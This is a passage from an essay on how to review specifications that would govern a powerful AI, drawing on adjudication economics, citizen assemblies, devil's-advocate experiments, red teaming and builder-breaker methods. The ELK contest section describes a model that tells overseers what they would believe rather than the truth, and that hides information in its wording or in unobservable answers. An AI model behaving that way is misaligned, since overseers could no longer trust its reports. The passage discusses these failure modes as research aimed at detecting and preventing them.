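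If the drafter and the auditor each knew the truth 60% of the time, nothing could be learned from their silence in this example, and the error would go back up to 20%. If the drafter always knew the truth, the error would disappear. In the working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), Shin makes the general point that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own information does not.

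The burden of proof should usually fall on the drafter, because they usually know the most about the specification, including which versions they tried and discarded. But this makes sense only for facts the drafter could have found out. If a tilt appears only after the deliberation has run for months, the drafter's silence about it proves very little.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) were less favourable to adversarial courts in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. In their model, an adversarial court estimates the truth from the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while a neutral investigator averages the whole sample. Neither regime dominates the other, because the parties are better informed but the investigator is neutral. A review that relies on each side's strongest evidence could be skewed if one party can run a hundred trials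 and show the most damaging one, while its opponent can run only ten.

Parties may also present false evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model parties who can misrepresent evidence in their favour at a cost. This is a minor worry for findings about the wording, since anyone can check them by rereading the clause. It matters more for trial runs, where a party could recruit participants who suit its case or discard runs it doesn't like, so auditors should have to hand over every run they carried out.

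### Paying for the search

The parties in a review have to look for evidence, and the convener, the person or body that organises the review, has to make the search worthwhile for them. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it can be cheaper to motivate two advocates than one neutral investigator.

In a simple numerical example, a clause may contain a mechanism that tilts it toward party A, another that tilts it toward party B, both, or neither. Looking for each tilt costs $3,000 and turns up evidence a quarter of the time. If the adjudicator sees evidence of only one tilt, they amend the clause to correct it. If they see evidence of both or neither, they leave the clause alone. The convener can't describe good evidence in advance, so an auditor's pay depends only on whether the clause changes, and in which direction.

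Suppose the convener hires one neutral investigator and promises a prize w if the clause changes in either direction. The investigator can expect:

- 0 from not searching;
- ¼w − 3 from looking for one kind of tilt;
- ⅜w − 6 from looking for both, since the chance that exactly one search succeeds is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = ⅜.

The second search costs another 3 but raises the chance of a prize by only ⅛, because if both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the investigator gets nothing. The prize must therefore be at least 24 to make the second search worthwhile. With a prize of 24, the convener pays 24 × ⅜ = 9 on average, although the two searches cost only 6.

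With two advocates, each looks for one kind of tilt and wins a prize only if the clause changes in their party's favour. This happens when their own search succeeds and the rival's fails, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. A prize of 16 is just enough to cover each advocate's search cost of 3, since 16 × 3/16 = 3. The convener pays 6 on average, and neither advocate earns a surplus.

The gap widens as searches become more likely to succeed:

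| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay, one neutral investigator | Average pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.75 | 6 |
| 25% | 9 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 6 |
| 50% or more | No prize is large enough | 6 |

If each search succeeds 60% of the time, for example, the investigator wins a prize 60% of the time after one search but only 48% of the time after two, so a sensible investigator would not do the second search.

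This argument assumes that the convener pays according to the decision. If the convener could pay 12 for each piece of evidence, a single investigator would do both searches for an average payment of 2 × ¼ × 12 = 6, and advocates would have no advantage. A review whose findings must name a clause, a direction and a mechanism comes close to paying for each piece of evidence, since an adjudicator can uphold each finding separately. The argument for advocates is stronger where reviewers' reputations depend on whether they got the text changed.

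*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to pay that depends on the information provided, and still concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. The example suggests why. Suppose each party would gain 10 from an amendment in its favour and lose 10 from one against it, and that its auditor shares these gains and losses. A prize of about 2.7 is then enough, because a successful search can both win an amendment and block the rival's. If the gain and loss are each 12, the auditors need no prize.

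Timing also affects the cost. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) let advocates search for two rounds and publish their first-round findings before the second. Suppose there is an even chance that a given tilt exists, and that one round of searching finds an existing tilt half the time. The first round then succeeds a quarter of the time, as before. After a failed first round, the second succeeds only one time in six, because the failure makes it less likely that the tilt exists. An advocate whose rival has already found something can at best get the clause left alone, so the convener has to pay for that result too. If each round costs 3, Beniers and colleagues' formulas give the advocate 18 if the clause stays as it is and 36 for a win. Since an idle advocate often collects the 18, each advocate has an average surplus of 12.75.

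The surplus falls to 1.5 if one advocate finishes both rounds before the other starts, because the convener can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first has found. The search then takes four rounds instead of two. The delay might be unacceptable for a budget, but it is usually acceptable for a specification that will govern a powerful AI.

### Where the assumptions fail

Animals, future people, and people who don't know about the review can't file findings. Large groups whose members each have a small stake also tend to stay away, because each member can leave the work to the others, while a company with a lot at stake will hire a lawyer.

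Dewatripont and Tirole's argument helps somewhat, since their advocates work for pay and need no personal stake. A convener can hire someone to argue for animals as easily as for farmers. It is harder to tell the advocate what to argue for. Nobody can ask future people whether they would accept a shorter deliberation in exchange for a better voting rule, and future people can't dismiss an advocate who gets the answer wrong. In practice, an advocate for animals may argue for whatever animal-protection organisations want.

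All the parties may also miss the same fault. If four auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their errors are independent, all four miss it less than 1% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, such as a shared education, all four may miss it up to 30% of the time. Stephenson lists strongly correlated biases among the known limits of pooling many people's judgments.

Other faults, such as leaving hunger out of a brain model, harm everyone about equally, so no party gains an advantage by exposing them. An auditor might still report such a fault out of public spirit, but each can leave it to the others. This is one reason to add opponents who have no stake.

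Auditors can collude. In the example with prizes of 16, both auditors find evidence one time in sixteen, and then the clause stays as it is and neither earns anything. If one hides their evidence, the other wins 16 and they can split it. The convener has then paid for an amendment that the full evidence doesn't support. Paying 12 for each upheld finding removes this temptation, because hiding a finding then costs the pair 12 and gains them nothing. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the organization of delegated expertise*, consider the risk of collusion in deciding whether to hire one expert or two, and work out how to pay them depending on what kinds of collusion are possible.

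Parties with a stake in the outcome can also trade concessions across clauses, which is harder to prevent. Two rival churches might each drop a finding about the other's extra seats and leave in place a membership clause that favours both over people with no religion. A trade like this looks like a successful compromise to anyone who sees only the final list of findings. If the rules required every finding to be recorded when an auditor first raised it, outsiders could at least ask why it was later withdrawn.

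Some parties raise objections to delay the specification. A party that prefers whatever happens without the specification gains from every extra month of review, even if all its findings are rejected. If an adjudicator needs two days for each finding, an auditor who files 150 takes up 300 working days. Parties can also threaten to leave. Their presence makes the review look legitimate, so a convener may give them a clause they want to keep them from leaving.

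### Stakeholder oversight of real deliberations

Organisers of real deliberations already use something similar to auditors who represent competing parties. In a deliberative poll, associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, discuss the subject with each other and experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. An advisory committee with members from opposing sides usually vets the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. This kind of review also works well for specifications. But the committee has to agree on one document, and its agreement shows only that no member still objects.

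Scotland's Climate Assembly has a fuller record, including a public dispute about bias. It brought together 108 randomly chosen people, who met online over seven weekends from November 2020. The law required two convenors independent of ministers and parliament (Scottish Government, *Scotland's Climate Assembly*). A secretariat organised the work, and a Stewarding Group of 25 people advised it. The group's role was to ensure balance and legitimacy, according to the assembly's page *Stewarding Group*. The Scottish Government's membership list includes a senior figure from the energy industry, a civil servant, representatives of young people, and the protest group Extinction Rebellion.

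Extinction Rebellion had campaigned for the assembly, and its two representatives soon helped change the question it would consider. The civil servants had proposed "How should Scotland respond to climate change?" At the representatives' suggestion, the Stewarding Group held a workshop, which produced a new question that asked how Scotland should change to tackle the climate emergency in an effective and fair way. In Bella Caledonia's *If Citizens Assemblies are the way forward* (2020), the representatives call the new question far stronger. It also assumes that there is an emergency and that Scotland has to change, both of which Extinction Rebellion already believed. Whether the workshop removed a bias or added one depends on which wording the members would have accepted as neutral, and there is no sign that they had agreed on this beforehand.

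The representatives resigned about a week before the first meeting. They complained that the secretariat, staffed by civil servants, had promised that the assembly could decide how serious the crisis was, but was treating the government's target of net zero emissions by 2045 as fixed. They also said that the secretariat had rejected Julia Steinberger as a lead expert on the economy because she supported Extinction Rebellion. In the BBC's *Extinction Rebellion hits out at Scotland's climate change citizen assembly*, a spokesman for the assembly replied that it wanted balanced evidence from a range of experts, and the government said that it had no influence over the content of the meetings.

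Later research published by the Scottish Government partly supports the complaints. The researchers found uncertainty about who had authority over what, including how the secretariat related to the government. The organising groups never resolved their disagreements about how closely the assembly should follow existing targets and how radical it should be. For many of the weekends, organisers made design decisions so late that the Stewarding Group had little chance to oversee them. Some interviewees thought the first two weekends did not convey how severe the climate crisis was.

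The representatives had also warned that the assembly might be able to reach only answers the government was comfortable with. This seems too pessimistic. More than a third of the assembly's recommendations included policies that the government then declined to pursue, while about a third broadly matched existing or planned policy. Nobody ran the assembly with different experts, so the figures don't show how much the choice of experts affected the result.

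The researchers also found that the evidence gave too little space to the impacts of climate change and adapting to them, compared with cutting emissions, and that the recommendations had the same imbalance. The representatives' resignation statement doesn't mention this. They complained about how fast and how radically to cut emissions, and people on either side of that dispute have little reason to ask whether flood defences are missing from the programme. Other members may have raised the subject in meetings, but the gap remained.

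The dispute was about a question, a target and a choice of experts, and a deliberation specification has to settle similar matters. The evidence applies less well to what happens after a party walks out. In their statement, the representatives urged the assembly's members to insist on hearing a wider range of views. Auditors who leave the review of a sealed deliberation can't appeal to the deliberators, and may not get another chance to change anything.

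### Choices for the convener

To check for gaps in who the auditors represent, the convener can list each part of the specification, such as membership, the reading list and the stopping rule, and ask which party a bias in each direction would harm. If a bias would harm none of the represented parties, no auditor has a reason to look for it. A few well-matched auditors are better than a large group, in which each can leave the work to the others.

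Adding an extreme party can also change how useful the others are. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the biased adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to exclude the aligned adviser, because this keeps the biased one truthful. A convener who wants candid auditors therefore has to choose them as a group. The drafter should have no part in the choice. The civil servants who ran Scotland's climate assembly invited Extinction Rebellion to help oversee it, according to Grassroots to Global's *Reflecting on interacting with a government-led Climate Citizens Assembly*.

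Scotland gave children a parallel process through the Children's Parliament, and the assembly's report included their calls to action. A parallel process works for people who can speak for themselves but would struggle to be heard among adults. Future people and animals, who can't speak for themselves, need a paid advocate with written instructions, the same budget as the other auditors, and the same right to appeal. It may be worth hiring two advocates who disagree about what future people would want, since a single advocate can present a personal opinion as the position of all future people.

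**How to fund and reward findings.** Making each party pay for its own auditors favours richer parties. *Extremists into Truthtellers* models a firm with high stakes and a consumer group with low stakes that both supply information to a government, and finds that they overspend on producing it in every equilibrium. Equal public budgets would limit this spending and let poorer parties take part. Paying for upheld findings encourages auditors to search in both directions, but also to split one fault into several findings, so payment should be per fault. A small charge for rejected findings would discourage delay, provided the budget covers a few honest mistakes.

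The convener can also use the rules of evidence to influence what auditors look for. Stephenson points out that someone who relies on others' research may gain by committing to give less weight to the evidence that is easiest for those researchers to collect. In a review, the adjudicator could give little weight to general complaints about wording and more to a measured difference between neutral variants, even if this occasionally means ignoring a good argument.

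The adjudicator should be independent of the drafter and have no known preference among the parties. In an example from Stephenson, an agency gains 25 from researching a risk when it can act on the answer itself, but only 16 when a legislature with somewhat different preferences can see the research and change the decision. Auditors will likewise do less work if they expect an adjudicator to use it for another purpose.

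Auditors may also do less work if the adjudicator is too willing to investigate, because they can leave the work to the adjudicator. But if the adjudicator trusts the auditors completely, nobody checks them. A reasonable compromise is for the adjudicator to decide based on the evidence the parties bring, under a stated burden of proof, and to recheck a few findings chosen at random.

The adjudicator also needs the power to delay the text. Scotland's Stewarding Group could advise, but organisers made some design decisions too late for the group to examine them. The convener should therefore set a date after which any change to the specification goes back to the auditors. The convener should also state in writing whether the drafter can refuse an upheld finding and, if so, who settles the dispute.

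## Appointed opponents and genuine dissenters

Auditors from competing parties have little reason to report a fault that harms every party equally, or to challenge a clause that every party likes. An appointed opponent can do both, but everyone else may treat the opponent's arguments as a performance.

The evidence on how well this works comes from other settings: the Catholic Church, experiments on group decisions, and interviews with people who attack AI systems for a living.

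### The Promoter of the Faith

For almost four centuries, the Catholic Church employed a permanent opponent in its procedure for declaring saints. Pope Sixtus V established the office in 1587. Its holder was a canon lawyer called the Promoter of the Faith, better known as the devil's advocate. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and gaps in the evidence, and he might argue that every miracle attributed to the candidate was a fraud. Another lawyer, God's advocate, argued for the candidate.

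The Promoter put his objections in writing, and the candidate's side had to answer them. No important step in the case was valid without him. Supporters therefore couldn't hurry the case past him, even when most of the people deciding it already favoured the candidate.

Pope John Paul II reformed the procedure in 1983 and removed most of this opposing role. The Promoter of the Faith now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess a case, votes with them and reports on the meeting. A different official, the Promoter of Justice, checks the accuracy of the inquiry into the candidate's life. The Church can still hear critics, and it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who recounts the case in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that Hitchens prompted better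 scrutiny of the evidence, although the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens believed what he said, but he was a witness in a single case and could not delay it or demand a reply.

Nobody can check who is really a saint, so the Church's history can't show whether the Promoter's office improved its decisions. Cases also took decades or centuries, and the Promoter was only one of several safeguards. The office is still a useful model for reviewing a specification, because the Promoter's power came from the procedure and didn't depend on anyone finding him persuasive.

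### Experiments on assigned disagreement

Researchers in business schools tested assigned disagreement by giving groups a company's problem to solve under different rules. Under devil's advocacy, somebody attacks the proposed plan. Under dialectical inquiry, the critic also puts forward a rival plan. Under consensus, the group talks until everyone can accept the result. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in 1986 and found that both kinds of assigned disagreement led to better recommendations than consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to go on working together.

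Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the difference. Groups with organised conflict made significantly better recommendations than their average member did, and consensus groups did not. The conflict seems to have helped groups use abilities their members already had.

Schwenk pooled experiments of this kind in a 1990 meta-analysis. Looking back on more than 20 years of research, Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques improved on expert advice that nobody challenged. Researchers disagree more about which technique is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments where business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long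 term than devil's advocacy or consensus, and they also liked it more, contrary to the earlier findings. This is some reason to let an opponent propose a replacement clause as well as attack the existing one.

Other experiments use a task with a correct answer, called a hidden profile. Each member of a group knows something that the others don't, and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which might make it harder to carry out their decisions.

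In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave the opponent's role to an AI model. Groups of three strangers chose the best of three candidates for an academic job in a text chat. Each person saw six ratings for every candidate, two of which nobody else could see, and each person's own ratings pointed to a different candidate. When a group agreed too quickly, the AI argued for an alternative, without knowing the ratings or the right answer. Of the 46 groups in each condition, 15 agreed on the right candidate without the AI, 26 when it addressed the whole group, and 26 when it messaged members privately.

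The AI also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so the experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from helping people agree, which is of little use in a review meant to find disagreement.

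In a hidden profile, the critic helps because someone in the group has a decisive fact. The closest equivalent in a review is a drafter who tried a different stopping rule, disliked the result and never mentioned it. An opponent who keeps asking about alternatives may get the drafter to disclose this. For most clauses, though, nobody in the group has a fact that would settle the matter, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their method helps when there is no correct answer.

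### When everyone knows it is a role

The business-school experiments compare assigned disagreement with having none. Nemeth wanted to know how it compares with disagreement that somebody means.

In her first experiment, begun in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation from eight bands, ranging from $1–75,000 to more than $525,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups everybody agreed, while in others one person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

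Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. The advocate's real opinion was either unknown, opposed to the assigned position, or the same as it. None of these versions significantly improved the number or quality of solutions, according to Nemeth's later account. Sincere dissent improved both. Even an advocate known to hold the assigned position had less effect than a dissenter with the same belief and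 script, so being asked to play the role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These results may not contradict the business-school findings, because the two lines of research measured different things. The business-school groups had to turn criticism into a joint recommendation, whereas Nemeth measured what individuals thought after reading a script, and neither of her tasks had a checkable answer. People can privately dismiss a devil's advocate and still have to fix the plan when a real flaw comes up.

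Nemeth's scripts gave every dissenter the same arguments, so her experiments couldn't test whether sincere dissenters find better ones. That limits how well her results apply to a review, where an opponent's main task is to find faults. They are more informative about how a drafter or adjudicator will receive a finding. If the same words have less effect once readers learn that somebody requested them, the adjudicator should judge findings without knowing which reviewers volunteered and which were appointed. The adjudicator can check a finding that names a clause, a direction and a mechanism, whoever wrote it.

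In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. But sincere dissent doesn't guarantee a better decision. *The dissemination of critical unshared information* describes hidden-profile groups that paid more attention to unshared information when a minority disagreed, but whose decisions improved only partly. Groups in which every member preferred a different option did better than groups with a single dissenting minority.

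The two kinds of dissent can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined people's tendency to keep putting money into a losing choice. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to split funds between two alternatives. The tendency weakened in groups that both disagreed at the outset and used a devil's advocate, possibly because the formal role gives people who already have doubts an opening to voice them.

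A dissenter who lacks power may be right and still have no influence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bolder one. The seniors could also decide on a bonus for the junior. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor, and neither choice had a correct answer.

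In some discussions, an AI regularly raised counterarguments of its own. Juniors rated the overall experience at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without the AI. In others, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but their rating fell to 2.92, and they felt less safe disagreeing than with no AI. Seniors admitted ignoring the messages because they came from a machine. Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

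*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a similar pattern. One junior felt less alone when an AI played devil's advocate, while another thought it was a waste of energy if the outcome would be the same. These results suggest that the organisers of a review should not rely on dissenters' satisfaction, since reviewers may enjoy a well-run process that changes nothing in the text. They also suggest that hiding a reviewer's identity behind an AI is a poor way to get a fair hearing. Removing the names while making clear that a person wrote the finding would be better.

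### How organisations weaken their own challengers

Companies that build AI already employ a kind of appointed opponent, the red team, which attacks a system to find harmful behaviour before the public does. A red team can demonstrate a fault by making the system misbehave, which a reader of a deliberation specification cannot do. Red teams still have problems, mostly because of the organisations around them.

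Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Eleven said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and means missing a deadline. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that the blue team should win to avoid trouble later.

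Another team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers had at first liked the fake disaster reports the team produced along the way, and thought they might be good publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which lay in the system's architecture.

Red teams also tend to have less standing than the people they challenge. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns. People in these positions may find serious faults, but they can't easily insist on a redesign.

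The organisation can also limit in advance what the red team can find. One expert worked from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tested whether a chatbot would repeat them. A team at a social media company divided a keyword list among its four members and discussed nothing beyond it. After reviewing 228 exercises, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the instructions red teamers receive limit the harms they can discover. The drafter of a deliberation specification could limit opponents in the same way by asking them to check the reading list for balance when the real problem is the choice of readers.

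Inviting the public doesn't remove this limit. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that the public had no direct say over systems still in development and could test only those that companies had already built.

Critics also suspect that some red teaming is for show. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses whether red teaming, which companies invoke whenever people worry about AI risks, is "security theater". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that it becomes a performance if nobody turns the findings into changes and checks that they work. They want red teaming to begin when people first propose a system, by asking whether anyone should build it.

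This evidence has limits. More than half of the red teamers in the Chinese interviews had under a year's experience, and nobody has counted the faults that survived because of an impatient manager. Singh's and Majumdar's groups also overlap, since the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit organisation, took part in both projects. But the complaints from these two groups match what the Chinese red teamers described, and the causes, such as deadlines, rank and dependence on the boss, are ordinary and would probably all be present in a project to write a specification. The consequences could also be worse there, because a company can often patch a chatbot after release, while a flawed specification might be harder to correct.

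### Choosing and protecting opponents

The first choice is between volunteers and appointees. A volunteer who dislikes a specification argues with conviction and may have thought about its faults for years. Cederborg found the fault in Bostrom's fallback lottery without being assigned to look for it. But volunteers choose what to review, so they may all criticise the voting rule while nobody reads the definition of a valid output. Some will also reject the whole idea of giving an AI a goal and have no interest in improving the details.

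A convener could start by inviting known critics, record which clauses they examine, and appoint opponents to cover the rest. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the critics could lose some of their influence if the convener appoints them as opponents, even though they already believe the case against the text. It is safer to pay their expenses and let them write in their own name.

The drafter should not hire, pay or dismiss opponents, or write their instructions. If an opponent and the drafter have the same boss, the opponent will find it hard to ignore the boss's hints about who ought to win. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, lets an opponent raise an unwelcome finding even in the last week. Some institutions go further and keep a standing unit of opponents. Israeli intelligence set one up after the 1973 war to challenge prevailing assumptions, because its analysts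 had wrongly agreed before the war that Arab troop movements were no threat.

A permanent opponent gains skill, but colleagues may come to see each objection as routine. Opponents may also run out of new ideas or grow close to the people they are supposed to challenge. For a specification that takes several years to write, the convener could replace half of the opponents each year. Newcomers would need time to learn the text, but they would read it without knowing which questions the group had stopped debating.

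Unlike an auditor with a stake, an appointed opponent may have no reason to search for faults except professional pride. Paying for each upheld finding adds a reason, but it also directs effort toward faults that are easy to find. Suppose an opponent's time costs $400 a day and each upheld finding earns $2,000. Searching is profitable only if a finding takes less than five days on average. A fault that takes 15 days to find would have to earn more than $6,000, so at $2,000 it would stay in the text.

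A salary pays opponents for long searches, but it pays a careless opponent as much as a diligent one. Adding a modest bonus for finding faults is probably the best compromise, and the convener can raise the bonus as faults become harder to find. The adjudicator will have to watch for opponents who present judgment calls as pitfalls to earn the bonus.

An opponent who reads early drafts can object while changes are still easy to make, and can see which versions the drafter tried and discarded. Early access also has drawbacks. A researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers would expect them. An opponent who has suggested wording for a clause may also start to defend it.

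One solution is to give some opponents every draft and keep others away until the text is nearly final. The second group can catch assumptions that everyone inside the project has stopped noticing, but the project must leave enough time to act on what they find. Drafters who are constantly observed may move their real discussions elsewhere, so the rules should cover the versions they test as well as the documents they circulate.

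In Lee's experiment, seniors could ignore an objection and make the decision they preferred. A drafter should instead have to answer each finding by amending the clause, explaining in writing why the mechanism doesn't work, or accepting the effect as a judgment call and giving a reason. If the drafter does none of these by a set date, the finding stands.

This duty gives an opponent with no rank or allies some of the old Promoter's power. It also takes up the drafter's time, but the adjudicator can limit this by dismissing findings with no stated mechanism before the drafter has to respond to them, and by grouping findings that describe the same fault.

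Drafters can also meet a requirement to answer objections by giving empty replies. If an opponent says that an early stopping rule favours the views people arrive with, "we considered this carefully" does not address the objection. The drafter would have to argue that people change their minds before the deadline, or that the parties want to favour existing views, and the opponent should have a chance to reply. If the drafter moves the deadline instead, the opponent has to review the clause again, because a later deadline may favour whichever side can hold out longest.

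## Challenging the text clause by clause

If the text keeps changing, a drafter can escape the duty to answer findings by saying that the latest version already deals with the problem or that the critic read an early draft. CEV is open to this kind of dispute because a later passage of Yudkowsky's essay makes some of its rules optional. Reviewers therefore need a fixed text and an agreed order of work.

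### From one version to the next

Nobody appears to have run the following procedure from start to finish on a deliberation specification. It borrows from software inspection and from the way alignment researchers criticise each other's proposals.

1. The convener freezes the text and gives it a version number. The frozen version includes every definition, appendix and piece of code that the text depends on. Anything the drafter has left for a later programmer gets a clause number too, so that reviewers can file findings against the gap.
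2. The convener assigns each part, such as membership or the stopping rule, to at least two reviewers with different viewpoints. Other reviewers look at how the parts interact. Eight parts make 28 pairs, so the convener may have to choose the pairs that matter most.
3. The reviewers work alone and file each finding in a fixed form.
4. The drafter answers every finding in writing by a set date.
5. The adjudicator decides which findings stand.
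6. The drafter revises the text, and the convener freezes the new version.
7. The reviewers recheck the old findings against the new text. They include the findings that the adjudicator rejected, because a revision can make a harmless mechanism harmful.

The form has five fields. A finding about QACI's treatment of invalid answers might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Answers that are not valid mathematics drop out, and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap |
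| Mechanism | A person who needs more time replies in ordinary prose, so only confident replies count |
| Direction | Toward conclusions that someone can write as a formula within a day |
| Who gains | Parties whose values are easy to formalise |
| Proposed repair | Treat an invalid answer as a score of 0.5 for every action |

The proposed repair does not change which action wins. Suppose 10% of the answers are valid, and they give action A an average score of 0.8 and action B an average of 0.6. Under the original rule, A wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Under the repaired rule, A gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 and B gets 0.51, so A still wins. The invalid answers add the same amount to every action, so the valid ones still decide the result. A reviewer who rechecked the finding would notice this and reopen it. The drafter could instead send the question back to the person for another day, or stop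 the AI from acting when too few answers are valid.

The adjudicator can use the "who gains" field to see which party might have evidence on the other side and whether the drafter gains. Reviewers should be able to leave the repair field blank, since someone can spot a serious fault without knowing how to fix it.

Some objections don't fit the form. In the 2012 forum discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant compared it to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. Another asked for something more precise than "it's wacky". An adjudicator should also ask for precision before dismissing a vague objection, because the critic may have a real mechanism in mind.

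### One counterexample is enough

A reviewer often has to invent a situation in which a clause gives a bad result. This is the breaker's role in what alignment researchers call builder-breaker work. The builder proposes a method and argues that it is safe. The breaker needs to find only one counterexample, a plausible situation in which the method fails.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he does this alone. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm and telling a story about how it could go badly wrong. If the story is plausible, he rejects the algorithm, even if he doesn't know whether the failure would ever happen. He also adds detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself.

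In one of his stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating physics at a very low level. This turned out to be impossible where the simulation had to include the computer running it. But an AI could cause the same trouble with a less detailed model that people still found alien, so the objection survived in another form. An adjudicator who sees a contradiction in a reviewer's finding should likewise let the reviewer try to fix it.

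In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest of this kind on how to train an AI model to answer honestly when it knows something that people cannot check. In the standard example, a thief could steal a diamond and feed a false picture to the camera monitoring it. The model may know about the theft, but its training may have taught it to give the answer that a person watching the camera feed would believe.

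Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed training methods and the organisers tried to break them with counterexamples. A proposal could win if breaking it required a counterexample that was not already on the list. When the organisers published a new counterexample, later entries had to survive that too. Each counterexample had to describe a concrete way the world could be. The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

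One group of proposals started from two cases in which the camera shows the same picture but the diamond is missing in one. An honest model answers differently in each case, while a model that repeats what people would believe gives the same answer in both. The entrants therefore suggested rewarding answers that vary. The organisers pointed out that a dishonest model could vary its answers at random.

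Another group suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task. A model could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by stripping out the wording or requiring consistent answers. The organisers replied that the model could still hide information in answers about things nobody can observe, such as events on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they gave a prize to a proposal that only this counterexample could break, and an honorable mention to one that the wording trick could defeat. Reviewers of a specification could similarly grade each fault by how much has to be true for it to appear.

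The organisers were surprised by how many proposals resembled one another and their own earlier ideas. They could sort about 90% of the proposals into a few families, each with its own counterexamples. A convener who invites 200 people to review a specification should therefore expect far fewer than 200 distinct faults. The organisers also admitted that they made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. An adjudicator could check for such drift by rejudging a few early findings at the end.

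The contest is only indirect evidence about reviewing a specification. It was about a training method, and the outsiders did the building while the experts did the breaking. In a review, outsiders would mostly do the breaking. The contest's rule about old counterexamples carries over well, because it serves the same purpose as rechecking successive versions of a text.

The rule that one counterexample is enough carries over to pitfalls but not to judgment calls. A breaker might describe a deliberation in which a late deadline lets the most stubborn party win. But an early deadline favours whichever party has the most support at the start, so the breaker has to compare the two before rejecting the late one.

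*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, treats it as cooperation between two people who guard against different kinds of error. In the essay's account, the breaker can attack an assumption by giving a plausible case where it is false, or find a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. The best counterexamples rule out many similar proposals at once. Builders can also make the weaker claim that failure is unlikely, but they then have to state the assumptions that make it unlikely.

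A commenter on the essay objects that builders who keep retreating from speculative dangers end up with a small, contorted set of solutions, and may have abandoned a simple idea that an experiment could have shown to work. The reply is that builders can argue back and return to a rejected idea when others fail. Drafters face the same danger, since a text that guards against every imagined failure may become too complicated for anyone to review. They can return to a rejected idea more easily if they record why they rejected it.

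### Experiments on reading a specification

Software engineers have tested different ways to divide the work of reading a document. Before writing a program, they often write a requirements specification, which sets out what the program should do. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* describes the usual check, in which several reviewers read the specification separately and then pool the faults they found at a meeting with its authors. Reviewers usually follow either a checklist or no set method.

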